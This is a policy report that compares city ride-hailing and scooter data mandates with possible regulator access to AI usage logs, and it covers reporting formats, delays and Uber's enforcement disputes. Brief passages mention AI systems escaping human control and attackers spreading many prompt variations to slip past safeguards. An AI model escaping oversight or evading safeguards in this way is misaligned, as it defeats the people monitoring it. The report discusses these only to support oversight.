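# What city mandates for ride-hailing and scooter data teach about regulators' access to AI usage data

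## What are mobility data mandates, and why compare them with AI usage data?

A mobility data mandate requires a transport company to give a public agency regular records of its operations, usually as a condition of permission to operate. Stephen Larrick gathered more than 60 data-sharing policies from local governments. He studied such rules at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2021 and 2022, after working for a technology company involved in them. Some of the policies cover home rentals through platforms such as Airbnb, while the mobility mandates cover ride-hailing and rented scooters and bikes.

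Ride-hailing companies, such as Uber and Lyft, use a phone app to match passengers with drivers, who drive their own cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2013) created a legal category for these firms, the "transportation network company", and required each one to hold a state licence, train its drivers and check their criminal records.

Dockless scooters came a few years later. A rider unlocks one with a phone and leaves it wherever the trip ends. A company generally needs a city permit, with conditions attached, to put a fleet on the street. In Los Angeles in 2019, the permit cost $20,000 a year plus $130 for each vehicle, or $39 for each one placed in a disadvantaged community, and a company could run at most 10,500 vehicles. Applicants also had to offer the city an API, an interface through which one computer system automatically requests or receives data from another.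 *Dockless On-Demand Personal Mobility One-Year Permit*, the application form from the city's transportation department (LADOT), lists the API alongside insurance and tax registration. The data had to follow the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), an open format that Los Angeles had begun in 2018 and that Smart Cities Dive described as a way to gather and compare companies' data in real time.

### What the cities wanted to know

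New York had a fairly narrow reason for its first mandate. Every for-hire car in the city belongs to a "base", a licensed dispatch company, and bases already had to keep a record of each trip they dispatched. If a passenger complained of an overcharge and had only the licence plate, the city's taxi regulator would look up the car's base and ask it for the dispatch record, which named the driver. This stopped working when app companies sent jobs to cars that belonged to other bases, often without those bases' knowledge. The car's own base then had no record of the trip, and the regulator couldn't tell which base did.

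The same gap existed after a crash or a speeding offence, in a part of the industry with over 70,000 licensed drivers. Yellow taxis didn't have this problem because equipment in the car sent their records to the regulator automatically. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2014) therefore proposed requiring every base to submit its trip records, each of which is one row of data about one journey. The commission said the rule "in essence automates existing requirements". It also hoped to learn where service was scarce and how many licensed cars were working.

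More reasons for collecting the data emerged after collection began. In February 2017 the commission voted to collect drop-off locations as well as pick-ups. Fortune (2017) said the purpose was to prevent overwork and fatigue among drivers, and reported that Uber had campaigned against the rule on privacy grounds. Streetsblog NYC's *TLC Votes to Require Uber and Lyft to Disclose Trip Data* (2017) stressed congestion and transit planning, because officials who know where trips start and end can see how the cars affect the rest of the network. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2021) listed purposes that included checking that drivers for the largest companies received the city's minimum pay. The reasons the commission gave in 2014 included neither fatigue nor pay.

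In Los Angeles, Bird and Lime put scooters on the streets without the city's approval. LADOT's *Year One Snapshot* (2020) describes operators crowding the sidewalks with devices so that a customer would always find one nearby. Residents worried about safety and about access for people with disabilities. In March 2018, the city council temporarily banned dockless vehicles while it wrote permit rules. Eleven companies then applied to run a total of 37,670 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Department of Neighborhood Empowerment, and eight received permits. Operators had two hours to move a badly parked scooter. Inspectors on foot probably could not have enforced that rule across a fleet of that size.

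### What an AI provider records

The AI counterpart of the trip record is the AI usage log, which is a provider's stored record of a request, the model's response and actions, the account, and the time. A provider here means a company that runs a model on servers and answers requests.

OpenAI tells its business customers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain their prompts, the model's responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated programs that look for harmful content. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, says classifiers label prompts and responses with a category of harm and a severity level. Such safety flags can be kept longer than the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a consumer chat that its systems flag as a violation for two years,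 and the classification scores for seven.

AI companies also hold more ordinary business data alongside the text. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter each request in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and can trace requests to an authenticated account. They also keep at least some information on which region served each request.

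Records of tool actions are the most scattered part of AI usage data. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or searching the web, as well as answer questions. OpenAI stores the state of agents on its service until the customer deletes it. But when an agent sends data to a tool that another company runs, that company's retention policy applies, so the AI provider doesn't hold all the records of what the agent did.

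Some customers' prompts and responses are not kept in the logs. OpenAI lets approved businesses choose "zero data retention". Anthropic offers a similar arrangement but withdrew it for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and each may look like an isolated request when read alone.

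Driver fatigue likewise can't be seen in a single trip record. Detecting it requires adding up a driver's hours, and because New York drivers may take jobs from several bases, only someone with every base's records can do that. An AI user who spreads a project over several providers would be just as hard for any one of them to spot, so a regulator has a reason to want the logs even if each company monitors its own service well.

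### Who might want to see the logs

In the European Union, the candidates are the European Commission, its AI Office and a panel of independent experts. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, after which the AI Office may evaluate the model and the Commission may request access to it. Access to a model is different from access to records of its use, though an investigator would probably want both. National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test what models can do and have an obvious interest in how people use them.

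State agencies also have a case for access to AI usage data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends better monitoring of AI after release and a system for reporting harmful events, so that government relies less on industry for what it knows about AI. Accredited researchers are another group that might get access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can already approve outside "vetted researchers" to receive internal data from large online platforms, and a similar scheme could cover AI logs.

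They would look for different things. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system escaping human control, finds that the most telling evidence is in cloud logs, billing records and API telemetry (data a deployed product sends its operator about how it is running and being used). This evidence will rarely appear in public sources. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that outsiders can see even less of the models AI companies use internally, where there are no customers to complain or journalists to notice problems.

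### The case for the comparison

Mobility data and AI usage data are comparable because, in each case, a private firm holds the only good record of an activity that affects the public, and already keeps that record to run its service. Uber has to know where a ride went to charge for it, and an AI provider has to count tokens to bill a customer. A government that requests the data is therefore asking mainly for a copy, so the dispute is about who may see the measurements rather than whether anyone can measure the activity.

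The first feature is, if anything, stronger for AI. A city official can count scooters on the street, but nobody outside the provider can watch a conversation with a model. The second feature is weaker. New York's bases had a legal duty to keep their records before they had to send them, whereas AI law has mostly concentrated on how companies build models. Ansari compared three schemes, from the EU, the United States (since revoked) and Britain, that set duties by the computing power used in training. None attached duties to how models are used. Exceptions elsewhere include the EU's requirement that organisations using "high-risk" AI systems keep the automatic logs they control. For most conversations, though, the provider decides how long to keep the record.

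A business can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and the retained prompts and responses then stay in that cloud. A regulator who asks Anthropic for them may be asking the wrong company, much as New York's taxi commission did when it called a car's home base for dispatch records.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which predates the current models, Whittlestone and Clark, one of whom worked at Anthropic, argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI even though the industry routinely produced useful data. They said in a footnote that governments should study what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to corporate information, although people sometimes read the paper as a call for access to company records. A mandate on the mobility model would go much further than they proposed.

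Usage data would supply only part of what an overseer needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after a model's release into data on how businesses integrate and use the model, data on how people use the applications built on it, and data on impacts and incidents. Trip records resemble the usage data, so they are less helpful for understanding incident reports, which companies send after something has gone wrong.

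Three differences limit the comparison throughout this report. AI conversations are text that can reveal an illness or a trade secret, while a trip record reveals a place and a time. An AI company needs no street permit, so a government cannot make it cooperate by threatening to revoke one. And some models run on a customer's machines or a private laptop, where the developer's logs don't record their use.

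### Four questions for every mandate

Saying only that a city "gets the data" means very little, because mandates differ in what the company sends, how detailed the data is, how fast the company sends it, and who may see it.

The questions come from *Reporting Mobility Data*, a 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body of transport ministries. The report's main argument is that the right answers depend on what a city needs the data for. A board of companies that included Uber and the scooter firm Voi paid for the report, which is a reason for caution about its recommendation that cities collect less data, but its reasoning is sound.

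| Job | What the company sends | Detail | Speed | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Where and when people travel | Aggregate data: counts or averages over many trips | Periodic | Planners, and often the public |
| Operations | Traffic flow, speeds, parked vehicles | Zones and time bands, without names | Minutes, for some tasks | Staff who manage the streets |
| Enforcement | Evidence of a particular violation | One vehicle or person | When a violation occurs | A few vetted staff, through a separate secure channel |

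AI oversight tasks similarly differ in the data they require. An agency that wants to know how many people ask chatbots for medical advice needs only totals, which can be a quarter old. To stop a hacking campaign in progress, it needs fresh data. To investigate one account, it needs the actual prompts, which very few people should read. An agency that builds a single feed for all these tasks will tend to collect data at the finest detail and highest speed that any of them needs.

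The reporting delay, the time between an event and when the regulator can see data about it, matters especially for AI because AI logs expire. Under New York's first schedule, September's records were due on 31 October (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2017), so data about a trip on 1 September could take 60 days to reach the regulator. By then, a default OpenAI log from the same day would have been gone for a month. A regulator that copied New York's timetable would need to require companies to keep records as well as send them.

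### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- 19 September 2013: California becomes the first state to regulate ride-hailing, by a unanimous vote that The Next Web's *California becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services* (2013) covered the same day.
- 20 November 2014: New York's taxi commission approves its trip-record rule, which takes effect on 31 December.
- January 2015: New York suspends five of Uber's six bases for failing to hand over trip records, as reported in TIME's *All But 1 of Uber’s NYC Bases Suspended*.
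- 2 February 2017: the commission votes to add drop-off locations, starting with the records for June.
- September 2018: the Los Angeles council approves rules for dockless vehicles, six months after banning them.
- 15 April 2019: companies with a one-year Los Angeles permit must start to comply with its terms, including the data requirements.
- 12 March 2020: the CPUC stops presuming that ride-hailing companies' annual reports are confidential. Lawyers suing Uber quote the order in *Plaintiffs’ Request for Judicial Notice*.
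- 30 July 2021: New York's revised trip-record rule takes effect, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *FHV Trip Records* (2021). The commission had proposed it to penalise late, incomplete and inaccurate records.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic begins to keep prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

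## What did companies have to send, and how quickly?

Los Angeles required scooter companies to send the city a message within seconds of each rental. New York's ride-hailing bases upload files of finished trips, long after the trips end. Chicago collects files monthly, and California collects them yearly.

### New York: files of finished trips

The rule that New York's taxi commission approved in November 2014 required little information. For each trip, a base had to give the date, time and place of the pick-up, the licence numbers of the driver and the car, and the licence numbers of both the base that dispatched the car and the base it belonged to. Listing both bases let the commission see who had dispatched a borrowed car. The record did not include the fare, the destination or the passenger's name.

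The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Launches For-Hire Vehicle Trip Record Submission Process* (2015) made the dispatching base responsible for the trip record, even if the car belonged to another base. Bases had to submit their records monthly until 31 July 2015 and weekly after that.

Bases used ordinary technology to submit their data. They uploaded a table as an Excel file or a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the columns. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission also prescribed the file's name, which consisted of the base's licence number followed by the dates. Its *For-Hire Vehicle Trip Record Submission Is Live* (2015) gives the example "B00000_20150101-20150228.csv". The rule applied to every base in the city as well as to Uber, and a neighbourhood car service with no programmers could probably follow it.

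From 2017, companies also had to report drop-off points. The City of New York's online code now also requires smaller bases to report whether the passenger shared the car with another customer and whether anyone cancelled. These bases have gone back from weekly to monthly reporting, and a record submitted at the deadline arrives four to nine weeks after the trip. A base that dispatched no trips in a month must file an affidavit saying so, which lets the commission distinguish a month without trips from a missing file.

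Uber and Lyft have to send far more. Since February 2019 the city has had a separate licence for companies that dispatch over 10,000 trips a day under one brand, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2023 High Volume FHV Trip Data*, and only these two now hold it. The commission's rulebook lists the required data in *Chapter 59 For-Hire Service*. Each trip record includes the time of the passenger's request, the time the car reached the pick-up point, the mileage, an itemised fare and the driver's pay. The companies must also report requests that never became trips because the passenger cancelled or failed to appear, the driver cancelled, or no driver accepted.

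Companies must also report on empty cars. From when a driver becomes available until they log off, the company has to record the car's position at least every 60 seconds, which produces at least 480 positions in an eight-hour session. The commission wanted this partly because its pay rules depend on how long drivers wait between passengers, which trip records don't show directly.

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) now requires companies to send the car's status and the distance traveled since the previous reading along with each position. A company that keeps a car off its app must also now give the reason. One permitted reason is "supply management", which in practice means the company already has as many drivers as it wants.

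The company records a car's position every 60 seconds, but the commission receives it days or weeks later. Under the rule, companies submit the files on a "bi-weekly" basis, which can mean twice a week or every two weeks, while the 2025 notice describes the reporting as monthly. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would have to set both the recording interval and the reporting schedule, because a provider could log an agent's actions to the second and still deliver the log a month later.

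### Los Angeles: how MDS works

With an API, one side runs a server and the other side's software sends it requests. MDS has separate APIs for when the city runs the server and when the company does.

With the Provider API, released in June 2018, each company runs a server that holds its records. The city's software requests the trips from a given period, and the server returns them. With the Agency API, released in April 2019, the city runs the server, and a company's software sends it a message whenever something happens to a scooter. The Open Mobility Foundation's *mobility-data-specification*, the project's front page, says that the city "pulls" data through the Provider API and companies "push" it through the Agency API.

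Whether a city pulls data or companies push it affects who controls the timing. A city that pulls data can wait until it has a question, and the company has some time to tidy its records first. When companies push data, the city builds up its own copy as events happen, whether or not it uses the data.

Los Angeles required applicants for its 2019 permit to offer the Provider API. LADOT also required companies to connect to each part of the Agency API within 30 days after the city announced that the part was ready. The Provider data had to cover every trip that started in, ended in or passed through the city. It also had to cover trips where a straight line from start to finish crossed the city, even if the rider had gone around it.

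Under the Agency API, a company registers each scooter with the city. It then sends "events", which are changes such as a rider unlocking the scooter or a worker collecting it, and "telemetry", which in MDS means only a list of timed positions.

Each event puts the scooter into a state. A scooter on the street may be available for rent, reserved, on a trip, or unavailable, for example because its battery is low. LADOT counts it towards the company's fleet limit in all four states, and stops counting it once a worker takes it away and the company reports the removal. The city can therefore keep a running total for each company by processing the events in order.

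LADOT's *MDS API Technical Compliance Overview* (2020) required notice to reach the city within five seconds of a rider unlocking a scooter to start a trip or locking it to end one. Companies had up to 24 hours after the trip to send its route, with at least one position for every 30 metres travelled in the city.

These deadlines were looser than the original plan. In LADOT's *MDS & One Year Permitting Overview* (2019), slides from a briefing for companies' developers, a company had to contact the city's server before it unlocked a scooter, so a slow response from the city could have kept the rider waiting. The April 2019 entry in *Releases*, the Open Mobility Foundation's log of changes to MDS, records that a five-second requirement for telemetry was removed. But the required location data became more detailed. A company that sent its routes afterwards had to include a position every 91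 metres in 2019 and every 30 metres a year later.

Los Angeles received the start and end of each trip live, but companies could wait until the next day to send the route, so city officials could not reliably follow a ride in progress.

LADOT tested the timing on the street. A tester found a scooter and compared its real condition with its status in the company's app and in the city's compliance app. The tester then rode it for more than six minutes and 1,200 feet, checked that the unlock and lock messages had arrived, and looked for the route 24 hours later.

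Fast messages can still contain inaccurate times. The Open Mobility Foundation warns that device clocks are unreliable, so a company can't be sure exactly when an event occurred. It has to reconstruct the timeline as well as it can and, above all, put the events in the right order.

### How a city publishes rules that software can read

The Policy API, added in October 2019, sends information from the city to the companies. The city publishes its rules on a server, and the companies' software reads them. Each rule is a short data file that might give a type of limit (such as speed or number of vehicles), a figure, the dates it applies, and the area it covers, which the companion Geography API supplies as a map boundary. When the city creates a new no-parking zone, a company's app can load the boundary and apply it without anyone at the company redrawing the map by hand.

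LADOT's *On-Demand Mobility Rules and Guidelines 2021* (2021) provided for the city to publish parking boundaries this way, along with "special operations zones", which were crowded areas such as Venice and Hollywood that had extra rules. Much of the document could never take this form. For instance, it required maintenance workers to wear sanitary gloves, and scooter data cannot show whether they do.

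### One scooter trip, message by message

In this invented example, a rider unlocks scooter 4417 in Hollywood at 8:00:00 on a Tuesday in March 2020, travels 2.4 kilometres and locks it at 8:12:00. Under that month's LADOT guide, the scooter's company would have to send these messages through the Agency API.

| What happens | Message | Main fields | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In February, the company adds the scooter to its fleet | Vehicle registration | Device ID, vehicle number, type, propulsion, year | Before the scooter goes on the street |
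| 6:10, a worker places it on the pavement | Event: `provider_drop_off` | Device ID, event type, time, position | 6:10 |
| 8:00:00, the rider unlocks it | Event: `trip_start` | The same, plus a trip ID | By 8:00:05 |
| 8:00 to 8:12, the rider travels 2.4 km | Telemetry: about 80 positions | Device ID and, for each position, time, GPS reading and battery charge | By 8:12 on Wednesday |
| 8:12:00, the rider locks it | Event: `trip_end` | Device ID, event type, time, position, trip ID | By 8:12:05 |
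| 21:30, a worker takes it in for charging | Event: `provider_pick_up` | Device ID, event type, time, position | 21:30 |

None of these messages contains the rider's name or account. The trip ID links the start and end of a ride. Between 8:00:05 and 8:12:05, the city knows that scooter 4417 is in use and where the ride began, but possibly nothing else.

The city could also request the same trip through the Provider API and compare the two versions. In the current version of MDS, the city's server answers every message with a success code or an error. For example, a company that leaves out a required field gets the error "missing_param" and can correct the message.

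If the rider had crossed into West Hollywood, a separate city, and stopped there, the company would have sent a `trip_leave` event at the boundary, and Los Angeles might never have received a record of the trip's end. The Open Mobility Foundation's *Mobility Data Specification* calls this a "dangling trip". Its current version has a separate trip message, which a company sends after the ride ends, wherever it finished.

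### MDS today

In November 2019 Los Angeles handed MDS to the Open Mobility Foundation, whose members are public agencies and companies. More than 200 cities and agencies in 21 countries use MDS, as do over four dozen transport companies. The Foundation has added an API that lets neighbouring cities share their boundaries and another for standard statistics. Companies can also send monthly reports of totals, such as the number of riders in a special group.

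A city agency can publish a list of the parts of MDS and the individual fields it needs, so that companies send only those.

Version 2.0, from December 2023, extended MDS beyond scooters and bikes to taxis, ride-hailing, shared cars and delivery robots. According to the Open Mobility Foundation's *Release 2023-12-18* (2023), companies can also send readings from sensors that detect when a scooter has tipped over or what surface it is on. Every vehicle state is now clearly either on or off the public street, which removes one source of argument over fleet limits.

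The Foundation supports only version 2.0 and its minor corrections. Schnuerle (2025), in *OMF MDS 2.0.2 Patch Released*, announced the latest correction in June 2025 and promised version 2.1 by the end of that year, with data on crashes and incidents and clearer support for robotaxis. In March 2026 the project's front page still listed 2.0 as the current release. Cities may therefore still be waiting for a standard way for companies to report crashes, eight years after MDS began.

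### Chicago and California

The City of Chicago's *TNP Reporting Manual* (2020) requires each ride-hailing company, which the city calls a "transportation network provider", to submit five CSV files a month, covering trips, drivers, vehicles, compensation and drivers' sessions on the app. The files are due on the 21st of the following month. Data on July rides, for example, is due by 21 August, between 21 and 51 days after the ride.

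The trip file has 29 fields, and the City of Chicago marks 14 of them as new in the 2020 manual. The older fields include the driver's licence number, the vehicle's identification number, the start and end times, the distance and a breakdown of what the customer paid. Companies had given the census block, a small area that the national census uses, instead of an address. The new fields include the driver's pay for the trip and coordinates to four decimal places, which locate a pick-up to within roughly ten metres.

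Chicago also has a format for vehicle positions every 60 seconds, the same interval as New York's, but companies send that file only when the city asks, rather than monthly. The same is true of a file of ride requests and of what the city's *TNP Reporting Manual* calls communication data, the notifications a company sends to influence where drivers go or how customers behave. The communication file would be unusual among these mandates because it records what the company did, while trip records mostly describe drivers and passengers.

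California's mandate is the oldest and slowest of these. The CPUC's 2013 decision required each company to file a yearly report as a spreadsheet, with columns for the date, time and ZIP code of every ride request and whether a driver accepted it. Companies also had to report how many hours and miles their drivers drove, and to describe complaints and accidents. Data on a request made just after one report's cut-off could take about a year to reach the regulator.

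The report came only once a year, but its spreadsheet had a row for each request. New York's reporting wasn't fast either, though it included minute-by-minute positions.

### Which jobs needed live data?

The best argument for live data was parking, because next-day data would arrive too late to reach a customer still standing beside the scooter. In October 2018 LADOT (2018) described a system that would respond in that moment. If someone tried to leave a scooter outside a proper parking area, the city's software would alert the company and the customer, and might stop the customer from ending the trip.

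The Policy API weakens the argument, though. A company's app can load the parking boundaries, compare them with the scooter's position and block the rider from ending the ride there, without sending the city any data about that rider. The city would then have to trust the company to apply the rule or check a sample of trips, which it could do the next day.

Other street management needs recent data, but not within five seconds. A delay of a few minutes would hardly affect enforcement of the two-hour limit for moving a badly parked scooter. An hourly count of the scooters on the street would probably catch a company that routinely exceeded its fleet limit. MDS also requires scooter companies to publish a separate public feed, which would let a city count the scooters waiting for a customer, but the city would need the companies' own data to count those in use.

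Companies had to send routes within 24 hours, but cities could have waited longer for most uses of them. The Foundation's list of uses for MDS includes choosing where to put bike lanes, finding riders who enter restricted areas, and investigating injuries and residents' complaints. A planner choosing a street for a bike lane needs months of trip data, while an investigator needs data on one trip, and only after someone has been hurt or has complained.

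Regulators could also wait for the data they used to calculate fees and set pay rules. In 2021 Los Angeles charged companies between nothing and 40 cents per trip, depending on the area, with payment due at the end of the following month. A monthly count of trips by area would have been enough to calculate the bill. New York's pay rules rely on complete records over long periods. When the commission revised them in 2025, it used data from the 12 months ending in April 2024.

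Driver fatigue is a harder case because New York might have benefited from faster data. The city limits drivers to 12 hours of trips in 24 hours unless they take an eight-hour break, and to 60 hours a week. Once the files arrive, the commission can total a driver's hours across Uber and Lyft and impose a penalty, but by then the driver has finished the shift. Intervening during the shift would require a live feed from both companies, which New York's mandate did not create.

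Some agencies have asked for live data without separating the tasks that need it from those that don't. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, says that real-time data and periodic reports together will help it manage permits, enforce their terms, evaluate its programmes and plan. Only some of that work depends on speed, since evaluation and planning could use old data.

California's yearly report is useful for questions that can wait, such as whether drivers turn down more requests in some neighbourhoods than in others, but not for problems a regulator has to fix this month. The public often waits longer for data than the regulator does. Schneider, whose website charts New York's taxi and ride-hailing figures, notes that the commission's published reports often run two to three months behind.

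The table gives the reporting delay for each mandate, along with what companies send and who receives it first.

| Mandate | Content | Finest detail | Reporting delay | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all bases, 2015 | Pick-ups, drivers, cars and bases | One trip | Monthly files, then weekly after 31 July | Taxi commission |
| New York, smaller bases, now | The same, plus drop-offs, sharing and cancellations | One trip | 4 to 9 weeks | Taxi commission |
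| New York, Uber and Lyft, now | Trips, fares, pay, failed requests and waiting time | A position every 60 seconds | "Bi-weekly" files under the rule; monthly according to the 2025 notice | Taxi commission |
| Los Angeles, scooter events, 2020 | Trip starts and ends | One scooter | 5 seconds | LADOT |
| Los Angeles, scooter routes, 2020 | Positions during trips | A position every 30 metres | Up to 24 hours after the trip | LADOT |
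| Chicago, monthly files | Trips, drivers, sessions, vehicles and compensation | One trip | 3 to 7 weeks | City of Chicago |
| Chicago, location files | Positions during drivers' sessions | A position every 60 seconds | Only on request | City of Chicago |
| California, yearly reports | Ride requests, drivers' hours and miles, complaints and accidents | One request | Up to about a year | CPUC |

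## How did cities make unwilling companies comply?

Uber refused demands for data in New York in 2014, Los Angeles in 2019 and California in 2020. It needed a licence or permit in all three places, and each regulator suspended that permission or threatened to. Uber's cars and scooters stayed on the streets almost without interruption, but each regulator eventually got most of the data or a binding promise of it.

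### New York: five bases closed for a day

In early October 2014, New York's taxi commission asked Uber's bases for electronic records of their trips from April to September. It wanted each trip's date, time and pick-up point, along with licence numbers. The commission had not yet passed the rule that made such reports routine, so it relied on a broader one. That rule required licence holders to "truthfully answer all questions" from the commission and comply with its directives, according to VICE News' *Most of Uber's Bases In New York City Have Been Suspended* (2015).

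Lyft complied, but Uber said the records were trade secrets, that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment (the US Constitution's limit on government searches), and that complying might breach its drivers' privacy. Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber in New York, said an inspector could check a paper binder once a week, but the city could mine a CSV file for Uber's growth, which the company wanted to keep secret. The commission described its new rule as automating an existing duty. Mohrer's fair point was that automation changes how much a regulator can learn from the same records.

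The dispute went to the city's Taxi and Limousine Tribunal, part of the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH). On 6 January 2015 the tribunal found five of Uber's six bases guilty, fined them $200 each, and suspended them until they produced the records. The bases had offered no evidence that they would lose their competitive edge or that the city was violating their privacy, according to *Uber bases suspended after refusing to hand over trip records* (2015). OATH's newsletter of decisions, *BenchNOTES* (2015), lists the case under the name of one of the bases, Weiter LLC.

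The fines totaled $1,000, a trivial amount for Uber. The suspension was a more serious penalty, but Uber could avoid it because each base was legally a separate company and the sixth was still open. PYMNTS's *Uber Keeps Going (Legally) In NYC Despite Suspension* reported that Uber planned to dispatch all its New York trips through that base, and that a commission spokesman confirmed this was legal. The bases already shared cars, which made the switch easy and had also made trips hard to trace.

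The suspension lasted only about a day. All six bases were open again by Wednesday morning, although Uber had not given in. A commission spokesman said that Uber had filed an appeal, which entitled the bases to a temporary licence while the appeal was pending, according to Business Insider India's *Uber's NYC Bases Are All Open For Business Again* (2015). An update to Engadget's *New York City suspends five Uber hubs until they divulge trip info* gives the same reason.

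Uber lost the appeal later that month and still didn't plan to hand over the data, according to a Daily News item listed in *Today's Headlines* on 23 January (Aaron, 2015). It is unclear whether the commission then closed the bases again, but it did get the records. Princeton University holds data that the commission released under a freedom of information request, including more than 4.5 million Uber pick-ups from April to September 2014, the months in dispute. The requester received the files in August and September 2015, so the commission had the records within nine months of the tribunal's decision.

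It's hard to say why Uber changed its mind, because the city's position had improved in other ways by then. The rule requiring regular reports had taken effect, so refusing to hand over the old records no longer kept the city from seeing Uber's business. The city had also started to bargain for data. In July 2015 the council shelved a bill to limit the growth of for-hire fleets, and Uber agreed to give trip data to a consultant for a study, according to the New York City Council (2015).

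Reporting then became routine fairly quickly. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission added nearly 64 million for-hire trip records for 2015 to its public website (*TLC Adds 2015 For-Hire Trip Data to Open Data Repository*, 2016). When the commission proposed to collect drop-off locations too, Uber objected that it already handed over the pick-up location of every ride, in a statement printed in Streetsblog NYC's *If Uber Wants to Operate in NYC, It Should Reveal Trip Data* (2017). Two years earlier, Uber had refused to provide pick-up locations.

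### Los Angeles: one company out of eight

Jump, Uber's scooter and bike subsidiary, held one of the eight permits in Los Angeles. Together the eight companies ran about 32,000 vehicles, which made about a million trips a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes*.

LADOT said Jump sent the city the starts and ends of trips after 24 hours instead of within five seconds, according to LAist's *Where Are You Going On Jump Scooters?*. Uber officials admitted that the company had never fully complied. In practice, the two sides were fighting over a day's delay, but Uber's stated objection was broader. It considered trip locations to be personal information, and said its privacy policy didn't allow it to share them without the user's consent.

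LADOT said it needed live data to check whether a Jump scooter was blocking a fire hydrant or a wheelchair user's way into a building. It also said it was worried that a day's delay would give Uber time to tamper with its records.

Seleta Reynolds, who ran LADOT, expanded on the second reason at a state senate hearing in February 2020. She said that if a tester unlocked a scooter and no message arrived, the city would know that all the company's data was "potentially suspect" (quoted in SmartCitiesWorld's *Uber files lawsuit against LADOT over dockless data-sharing*). This is a good argument for spot checks but a weaker one for fast reporting. A tester could check for the trip in the next day's data instead, as long as the company couldn't tell which riders were testers.

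LADOT suspended Jump's permit in autumn 2019 and gave the company until that Friday to appeal or leave the city. Uber, which owned Jump, called the suspension "patently unfair and improper", threatened to sue, and questioned a review process that the city had created only a month before. Uber also appealed, which kept Jump's vehicles on the street, as in New York.

The other seven companies sent the data, though not all willingly. Lyft had written to LADOT that the collection violated its customers' reasonable expectations of privacy and, by its own account, never got an answer. It kept sending live data and hoped that Uber's threatened lawsuit would start a more serious discussion.

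In February 2020 a hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension. According to Smart Cities Dive, he found that Uber had not provided evidence that anyone had used MDS data to identify riders, but also that the city had not properly explained how the data could solve problems. His criticism of the city didn't change the result, presumably because the permit required the data and Uber admitted that it wasn't complying. The permit was therefore a powerful enforcement tool, but the hearing was a poor test of whether the demand was sensible, because LADOT could win without showing that it needed the data.

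In March 2020 Uber told LADOT that it would comply. About two weeks later, it sued the city over the same requirements. On the day LADOT received the suit, it said that all eight companies were following its rules. Melanie Ensign, who managed Uber's communications on privacy and security, told SmartCitiesWorld that Uber had warned the city in October to expect a lawsuit if Uber saw no improvement.

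When Uber sued, the suspension had already led it to agree to comply. The suit was about whether Los Angeles could keep demanding the data, and its outcome is unclear.

### California: from $59 million to $150,000

 

Uber had fought the CPUC over data before. In July 2015 a CPUC judge rejected objections by Uber's subsidiary Rasier-CA to a demand for information, calling them "factually and legally unsupported". 48 Hills (2015) reported that Rasier-CA would be suspended in 30 days unless it appealed or supplied the information. Six months after the judge's ruling, the commission itself found the company in contempt (California Public Utilities Commission, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt*, 2016).

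The next fight began with Uber's US Safety Report, which the company published voluntarily in December 2019. The report counted 5,981 claims of sexual assault and harassment in 2017 and 2018. Two weeks later Robert Mason, an administrative law judge who heard cases for the California Public Utilities Commission, ordered Uber to give details of every such incident in California from 2017 to 2019. Uber had to state the date, time and place, describe what happened, and give the full name and contact details of each witness, who could include the victim. It also had to name the employees who had taken the complaints and those who had written the report. The commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Mason* (2020) reproduces the questions.

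Uber objected that it would be putting victims' names into a public proceeding. In January 2020 Mason changed the order to let Uber file the details of the assaults under seal, where only the commission could read them. Uber said that it had received 1,243 reports in California and explained how it investigated them, but it still refused to provide the details of each incident. It then filed two motions, one to pause the order and one for the full commission to reconsider it, and nobody ruled on either for almost 11 months.

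In December 2020, Mason fined Uber $59,085,000 and said the commission would suspend its permits if it didn't pay and comply within 30 days. In the same decision he dropped the most contested part of the demand, the victims' names, although he was fining Uber for refusing to provide them. He told Uber to work out a code with commission staff to replace the names.

The size of the fine depended heavily on how Mason counted offences. State law allowed up to $7,500 per offence and made each day of a continuing violation a new offence. He counted 303 days, from 1 February to 30 November 2020, so the fine came to $2,272,500 for each item Uber withheld.

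He then split the questions into 16 items under the first order. For example, he counted the date, time and place of an incident as three items, and an employee's name, job title, contact details and responsibilities as four. He counted the ten items about assaults a second time because Uber had also refused to file them under seal. That made 26 items at $2,272,500 each, for a fine of $59,085,000. If he had counted each of the seven unanswered questions once, the fine would have been about $15.9 million.

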